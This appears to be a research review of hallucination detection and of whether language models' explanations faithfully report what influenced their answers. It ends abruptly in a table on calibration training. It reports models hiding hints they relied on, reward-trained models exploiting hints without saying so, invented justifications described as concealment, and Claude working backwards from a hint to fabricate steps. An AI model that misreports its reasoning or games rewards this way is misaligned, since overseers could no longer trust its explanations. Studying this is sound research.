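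The loss on known people came almost entirely from unnecessary refusals. In a closer analysis of a mid-sized model, the researchers found that when asked about someone in its training data, it almost always either answered correctly or said "I don't know". So the model was mistaking known people for unknown ones, as well as the reverse. This may be because a model that can predict nine birthplaces out of ten from surnames gains little by memorising individuals, and therefore keeps a weaker trace of who appeared in its training data.

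Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not improve performance. This range is narrow, and the task left little room for larger models to do better. The training text contained 60,000 facts about 10,000 people, so even the smallest model had more than 1,600 parameters per fact.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested a much wider range of model sizes, from 3 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and 1 to 70 billion for Llama. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer under greedy decoding and in all 15 random samples. As model size increased, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Spurious associations can cause self-consistent errors, but ordinary false beliefs can too, so the result is indirect evidence about associations.

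### Why confidence cannot separate recall from inference

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified learner. Each person is a point on a sphere, and the learner predicts a label of +1 or −1. In a region covering about a fraction ρ of the sphere, a simple pattern predicts the label 99% of the time. Elsewhere both labels are equally likely, so the learner can only memorise them. The learner outputs a number, usually between −1 and +1, whose absolute value serves as its confidence. A detector flags an answer when the confidence is below a threshold.

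The theorem covers kernel regression, a method that predicts a point's label from the labels of training points, giving more weight to those nearby. The outcome depends on how the learner handles the coin tosses:

- A learner that smooths them away learns the pattern but forgets individuals. It is confident about strangers who fall under the pattern and unsure about people it has seen who don't.
- A learner in which each training point affects only its immediate surroundings memorises everyone and outputs zero for strangers. Detection is then trivial, but the learner has learned no pattern at all.
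- A learner can also memorise every training example while still predicting well on new ones, which is closest to what people want from a language model. With enough data, its expected confidence about a stranger who falls under the pattern approaches 0.98 or more, so no fixed threshold below 0.98 will reliably flag the answer.

The figure of 0.98 is the average label where the pattern favours +1, or 0.99 minus 0.01. The learner's confidence is well calibrated, since 99% of those answers are right. The theorem shows that a learner that generalises can't use its confidence to separate what it saw in training from what it inferred. It doesn't rule out that some other signal in a network could do so. It also applies only loosely to language models, because kernel regression describes extremely wide networks under special training conditions.

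### Tests on GPT-5 and three other models

Nobody knows ρ for real training text, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in. For each SimpleQA question, they took the model's most common answer in ten attempts and counted the articles that mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. They divided this count by the number of articles that mentioned either entity, then sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

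The researchers used GPT-5, a closed model, and DeepSeek-V3, an open one, through online services that return only the models' output, so they measured only each model's stated confidence and how often it repeated the same answer. Both measures rose with co-occurrence. They ran the same five detectors as before on two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. All five detectors did steadily worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest co-occurrence.

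When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the correct one (0.0099). Adve's name had almost no overlap with either, so the model seems to have based its answer on her profession.

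Co-occurrence is a weak measure of *spurious* association, though, because names also appear together when a true fact connects them. Barack Obama appears in articles with both Honolulu, where he was born, and Chicago, where he made his career. If answers with high co-occurrence are also more often right, a model should be more confident in them, so the rise in confidence is poor evidence on its own. The drop in the detectors' performance is better evidence, but the groups may differ in other ways, such as how well known their subjects are.

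### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, avoided this problem by looking inside the model for the association. They illustrate the idea with two errors. A model that has read nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, a guess that has little to do with her. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago has drawn on something it did learn about him. The researchers call the guess about Johnston an unassociated hallucination and the error about Obama an associated one. (Their example of the same link giving a right answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there.)

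These are only illustrations. To avoid ambiguous answers, the experiments covered only a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B completed 12,293 sentences about these facts, 3,506 of them correctly.

To sort the errors, the researchers reran each prompt while blocking later tokens from attending to the person's name, and measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities. They labelled an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

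The two groups differed in how easily detectors could tell them from right answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| Source of the score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
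| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that reaches the last token before the answer. When the model has stored a lot of information about a person, the middle layers pass it to that token, and the hidden states for different people become less similar. When the model has stored little, the wording of the prompt still dominates the hidden states, so they stay similar and a probe can learn to recognise them. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity between hidden states (where 1 means the same direction) was about 0.5 for unassociated errors and about 0.2 for both associated errors and right answers.

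Associated errors are more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of errors about the least popular people and 29% of errors about the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, overall detection scores will be higher on a test full of obscure people than in actual use.

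Training the model to refuse gave a similar contrast. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged right answers, the model refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. After the same training with associated errors, it refused only 33% of the questions that had led to associated errors. The version trained on unassociated errors refused questions that had led to associated errors no more often (28%) than questions the model had answered correctly before training (29.5%).

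### How far the labels decide the result

This result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Right answers to such questions tend to depend on the person's name. The researchers labelled an error "associated" if it depended on the name at least as much as the average right answer, then found that associated errors resemble right answers internally. A probe on attention to the name should also separate unassociated errors from right answers well, because the researchers selected those errors for depending little on that attention.

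They acknowledge that the strong effect of blocking attention is expected. They reply that they also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and that these states mattered for both associated errors and right answers. This adds some support, but less than it might seem, because attention from the name carries information from the name's hidden states to the last token. An answer that depends on this link will usually depend on the hidden states at both ends.

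The refusal results are harder to explain away, because the labels don't guarantee that a model will fail to learn a distinction its developers train it to make. It is also unclear whether "associated" is the right word, since blocking the name shows that the answer depended on it but not why. A model that had learned nothing about Brenda Johnston would still depend on her name if it invented a father called Johnston for her.

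Tan and colleagues sorted errors by the model's answers rather than its internal processing, which avoids the circularity. They found a smaller drop in probe performance. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, a probe's AUROC was 0.92 when the errors varied between samples and 0.79 when they stayed the same. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.46, as expected of a method that looks for disagreement between samples. So a probe can still find many errors that a model repeats every time.

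*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, tested on questions about company filings. On answers that a model repeated in all eight samples, probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the models' outputs. The probes were most useful when a model had read the right numbers but combined them wrongly, which isn't an error of association. However, a probe on a network with random weights still reached about 0.63 by using surface features of the text, and a probe read before the answer began recovered most of the advantage, so much of the signal may reflect which questions are hard. The probes' AUROCs also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them between two sets of financial questions.

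### Detectors built for these errors

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models rarely make the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read each answer and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

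The details suggest that self-monitoring contributes little to the improvement. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825, while a probe on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another developer, had an AUROC of 0.813. When Qwen2.5 72B was the second model, the best weighting gave the original model's hidden states zero weight and had an AUROC of 0.869.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used a single model. They blocked attention from the key words of the question and checked whether this changed a probe's prediction of whether the answer was correct. The prediction changed mostly for popular subjects, where the model was also more accurate. For obscure subjects, the probe could often make the same prediction from the answer alone. Using separate probes for the two cases improved detection by up to 10%. But the test set mixed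 all kinds of error, so the gain may not extend to errors caused by spurious associations.

Detection is more likely to work when the model knows enough to avoid the mistake, unlike when it guesses from a surname. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested leading models on questions where a familiar association conflicts with the condition that decides the answer, such as which of two scientists fits a description. The models often chose wrongly even when separate questions showed that they knew the relevant facts. Putting the scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors.

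*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) presents a detector for this situation. In one of its examples, the model has to decide whether a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. This is probably because it links Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton, although both men recorded for the label.

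The detector first blanks out each key phrase in turn, to find one that strongly affects the model's preference between the two answers. It then removes that phrase and repeats the test on what is left. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading phrase tends to let the right answer through, and the remaining evidence now has a strong effect. If the original answer was right, removing its support tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier learns to tell these patterns apart. The AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were:

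| Detector | Scientists, facts known to the model | Scientists, all questions | Trivia | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing key phrases | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| Best of three using hidden states | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| Best of three using repeated answers | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 |

The method's success does not prove that it works for the reason Tong and colleagues propose. It did best on trivia, yet by their own classification only 11.2% of the trivia errors came from a distracting association, while 47.6% came from false knowledge, so the classifier must also be using other differences. The method also needs a rival answer for comparison and many runs of the model for each question, although screening the phrases first reduces the computation with almost no loss in performance. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles did even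 better on the questions about them, scoring 0.926 and 0.987.

Tong and colleagues have more direct evidence that training frequency creates such preferences. They further trained three models on facts about invented people, including facts that two people shared, and varied how often one shared fact appeared with one of the two people. The more often the fact appeared with that person, the more the models favoured them when a question mentioned the fact. The effect was about a tenth as large in Llama 3.2 as in Ministral 3.

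Removing phrases and comparing the model's runs can reveal a dependence that no single run shows. For the 1,000 unseen people, removing the surname would show that every answer depended on it, though not which 99 were wrong. A reader would still want to know that a birthplace was inferred from a surname, even if nine in ten such inferences are right.

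## Asking a model what influenced its answer

A user who wonders whether a model inferred a birthplace from a surname can ask it. The model will give a reason, but it may be one that people often give rather than the one that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the answer. To check this, they need to know of at least one influence, so they usually add one themselves.

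### Four outcomes of a cue test

In a cue test, researchers put a question to a model twice, the second time with an added cue, such as a hint or an extra word. They see whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a prompt in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". The researchers then change the prompt so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, which has four possible outcomes:

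| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes to "to take credit" | Faithful: the model reports a real influence | Unfaithful: the model omits a real influence |
| Answer stays "to be helpful" | Unfaithful: the model reports an influence that made no difference | Faithful: there was nothing to report |

The word "secretly" is a sensible reason to suspect Jordan's motives, so a model that changes its answer because of it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The test checks only whether the model reports the influence. The test can also misjudge the case at the lower left, where the explanation mentions the word but the answer stays the same. The word might have made the model more confident that Jordan is a modest helper, and the explanation would then be right to mention it.

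Cheah and colleagues score a model by the correlation between influence and mention over many questions. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the numbers of cases in the four cells, read from left to right and top to bottom, the correlation is

$$\varphi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose a cue changes 50 of a model's 100 answers. If the model mentions the cue in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, the correlation between mentioning the cue and being changed by it is 0.6. The correlation would be zero for a model that mentions the cue in 40 of each, because its explanations don't help predict when the cue mattered. Most cue tests include only the changed answers, so both models would score 80%.

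A model's answer can change for reasons other than the cue's meaning. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can be enough to change one. So an explanation that doesn't mention the cue "secretly" may be correct even though the answer changed. Researchers can only tell by running the same prompts several times and trying other harmless edits.

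### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts the position of the right answer followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

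Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Models tended to write longer reasoning when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

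In 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 685 billion parameters. The study used 498 questions and six similar kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. These are the results for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text:

| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
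| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ and OLMo 3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

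Some of these answers may have changed by chance, because Young asked each question only once without a hint. The sixth kind of hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, changed only 186 answers, about 3% of runs, and this gives a rough upper limit on the number of chance changes. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were due to chance, and the models never mentioned the hint in those cases, the rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same correction would raise the last row only from 79% to 84%. Chance could explain part of the gap between the hints, but probably not all of it.

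The higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient judge. On the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a second method that accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis, so a keyword search will count more acknowledgements than a judge that looks for reliance.

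A user may not see the model's reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompts told the models to select one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

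### Asking after the answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the influence in the model's reasoning instead of the question. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning with a reason to leave out an obvious choice. For Einstein, the plausible version was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the extreme version was that he was human and the model hated humans. The obvious choice appeared in more than 99% of normal lists, but in only 7% to 44% after an insertion. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. The table shows how often it gave the inserted reason as its own:

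| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models didn't give the inserted reason, they made up others, such as wanting to represent a wider range of fields. Missing information can't easily explain the gap between the two columns, because each model had the same access to both kinds of reason. Training an assistant not to express hatred of humans may also make it less likely to report such a sentence. Hao and colleagues call the false explanations concealment, and found that directions associated with deception and sycophancy were strongly active during them. But the researchers wrote the inserted sentence, so a model that disowns it isn't clearly lying.

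The percentages also seem to cover every list, even those that still contained the obvious choice. With a plausible reason, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still contained it. If the model gave the inserted reason only when it had followed it, it would have given that reason for about 63% of the other lists. The low figures for extreme reasons would change much less.

A model's explanation can also be wrong when the true one would not be embarrassing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced two parallel paths through the network, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1.

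Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so the account of the two paths may be incomplete. The account is still good evidence that a correct and sensible explanation can describe a different process from the one that produced the answer. In another case, the researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a wrong hint about the result. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to it, so the written steps appeared to support an answer it had taken from the hint.

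### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe most of what drives a model's decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. For example, a model read a patient's description and decided whether the patient had heart disease. A second model saw that answer and the description of a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It then predicted the first model's answer for the similar patient, once without the first model's explanation and once with it.

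The difference in the predictor's accuracy is the simulatability gain. Because there is less room to improve when the predictor is already accurate, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it gains 10 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of 33%. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points, but the normalised gain is 50% because only 10 points were possible. Zero means that the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means that they misled the predictor.

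The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Averaged over five predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. They helped most with diabetes diagnoses (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%). Some of the shortfall came from models answering inconsistently. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have reached only 77.8%, while its explanations achieved 35.6%.

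Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

An explanation might help a predictor just by showing how a sensible person would reach that answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Normalised gains were 30.2% to 35.9% with the original explanations, depending on the model family, and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements. The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the replacements provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

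Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Reasoning models could have gained the advantage by rereading their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models don't write out any reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Even this advantage doesn't require a model to inspect how it reached a decision. A model that considers chest pain an important sign of heart disease will tend to use it in diagnoses and cite it in explanations, because both draw on the same belief.

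They also argue that cue tests are becoming less useful because better models are no longer misled by the cues. This is only partly true so far, since Young's 12 models changed their answers to match the hints in 20% to 45% of runs, and newer closed models also sometimes follow wrong hints.

### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models influences whose exact strength the researchers knew. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to +100. Macbeth always preferred the flat with the higher total

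$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where *x_i* is the flat's rescaled value on attribute *i* and *w_i* is the weight. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without ever showing them the weights.

The researchers used 50 new choices per decision-maker to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.54, the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so they were informative but far from exact.

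These reports can't come from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, reported weights with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation.

The experiment doesn't show whether a model monitors its decisions as it makes them or recalls something it stored during training. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models that Macbeth likes high ceilings, much as they learn facts about anyone else. They could use that fact both to make choices and to report what influenced them. Plunkett and colleagues say that they didn't test for introspection and that fine-tuning may have instilled the accurate reports as a side effect. Researchers could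 test this by steering the model's hidden states, without further training, so that it gives ceiling height a different weight. Its reports should change with its decisions if it monitors them, but stay the same if it recalls a stored fact.

Training improved the reports. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to guess, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports for these characters, so this result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one with random weights.

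### Rewarding faithful explanations

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to report cues. Some cues were single words, such as "secretly", in random places, and others were opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. The team collected each model's answers with and without a cue, then balanced the data so that the cue had changed half of the answers.

One version of each model learned to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether a cue had changed its answer. When the cues were random words in new questions, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain an answer, these models still tended to leave out the word that had influenced it.

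Another version learned from rewards, which an explanation earned if it mentioned a cue that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For a model that mentions the cue half of the time, this means mention matches influence in about 77% and 70% of cases. For opinions, the paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error.

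The skill transferred to new sets of questions better than to new kinds of cue. Llama trained on random-word cues scored only 0.178 on opinion cues, training on opinion cues did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues also recorded which cues were influential before training and did not update the records afterwards. As training changed a model, its answers may have moved towards those records, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest.

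The task also doesn't require a model to consult its own processing. In the reward training, the model saw the question, the cue and its answer in a fresh context before it wrote the explanation. If the teacher favours A and the model has answered B, any reader can tell that the teacher probably didn't persuade it. To check whether the model does more than infer influences from these records, one could train a second model on them, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK), and compare how well the two models predict what influenced the first model's answers.

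### Testing the reason a model gives

If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that some fact was missing, researchers can also test that reason by supplying the fact and checking whether the answer changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on small open models. The models chose between possible answers to factual questions, such as films, each with a short profile. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the film whose director died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

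Across 387 such cases from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the missing fact alone changed the model's choice 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone, so the stated reasons had some connection with the choices. However, the difference wasn't reliable with three other models, or with the original three when they had six options instead of four.

The most reliable result was that, with six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to an option's profile was more likely to make the model switch to that option if the model had named it as the one it rejected. Some switches that look like a response to the missing fact may therefore be a response to any edit to that profile. About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing.

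### Influences that nobody thought to test

Rastogi's method can test only the reasons a model gives, and a cue test is limited to the cues an experimenter thought to add. A model that reports every added cue may still leave out an influence that no one has considered.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated part of the search. A language model reads 30 job, loan or university applications and proposes features that might affect decisions. Other models rewrite hundreds or thousands of applications with and without each feature, and the system compares the tested model's decisions on the two versions. The system reports a feature if adding it shifts decisions in one direction and the tested model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. To avoid false discoveries, the system requires stronger evidence when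 it tests more features.

The researchers applied the system to seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as an insurmountable concern in the application without the religious affiliation, but as outweighed by good credit in the one with it. Using the system, they also found that QwQ-32B invited job applicants to interview 4 percentage points more often if they spoke Spanish, an effect that earlier manual studies had not examined.

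The loan result also shows how explanations can do well on one measure of faithfulness and poorly on another. Income and debt probably decide most applications, so an explanation that mentions only those would help an observer predict the model's decisions. But it would leave out religion in the few cases where religion changed the decision.

The automated search widens the range of cues, but only to those that a language model generates after reading a few applications. The search would be unlikely to produce a grammatical pattern like the one that makes a model answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" Adding cues also would not have revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, because the method in its explanation and the one it used start from the same two numbers.

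## Training models to predict and describe their own behaviour

Cheah and colleagues trained models to report cues more accurately, but the models may only have become better at guessing from the text. The same doubt applies to any trained form of self-monitoring. Researchers can test for this by measuring how well the new skill generalises beyond the training examples and whether a second model learns just as much from the same examples.

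### Predicting accuracy before answering

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

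The target for each question was the probability the original model gave to the right option. The researchers predicted it by adding small trainable components to a copy of the model and a linear probe to the copy's last layer. The confidence is therefore a number read from the probe, not text the model generates. The trained copy can no longer answer questions, so it predicts the original model's accuracy.

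Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics, though some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then compared this confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are. If the model spreads its probability over *M* options with entropy *H*, then

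$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. It used multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included harder multiplication and single-digit addition and subtraction. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. When models trained on arithmetic answered academic or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

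The models learned to track consistency early in training. With more training, they predicted their accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical questions they had trained on, but not on new topics.

### Why consistent errors go unnoticed

Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each:

| Question | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Consistency |
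|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| The model is guessing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| The model has a false belief | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is the same for the first and third questions because the formula doesn't depend on which option is right. A model that bases its confidence on consistency will therefore warn only about the guess and give these two answers equal confidence, although one is almost always right and the other almost always wrong.

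This also explains why, in the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options is right 25% of the time. A model can do worse only by favouring a wrong option, and the consistency of its answers can't reveal that the option is wrong. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training also worked poorly on errors that came from an association.

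Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge because it concerns the model's own answers. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, since an observer could also learn which topics a model is good at. The arithmetic result may instead come from the copy being better at arithmetic than the original. The training targets contain information about the right answers, so with 108,000 questions the copy could have learned to do sums that the original gets wrong, and could then recognise the original's consistent errors.

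The last layer feeds directly into the output probabilities, so a probe there might just read consistency from them. Yax and colleagues therefore retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still tracked consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic nearly disappeared. This suggests that information about an answer's consistency can be available well before the output, although the retraining may have helped put it there.

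### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model typically earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty known as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

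$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0.45 for stating 50%. When *q* equals *p*, the average reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

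The Brier score alone lacks this second property, because a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score causes the same problem. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, even if the model stated 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

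The reward doesn't teach the model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10%, so the model should always answer. The user or another system then has to decide what to do when its stated confidence is low. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model should decline to answer when its confidence is below the threshold.

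Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would meet different degrees of uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
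|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
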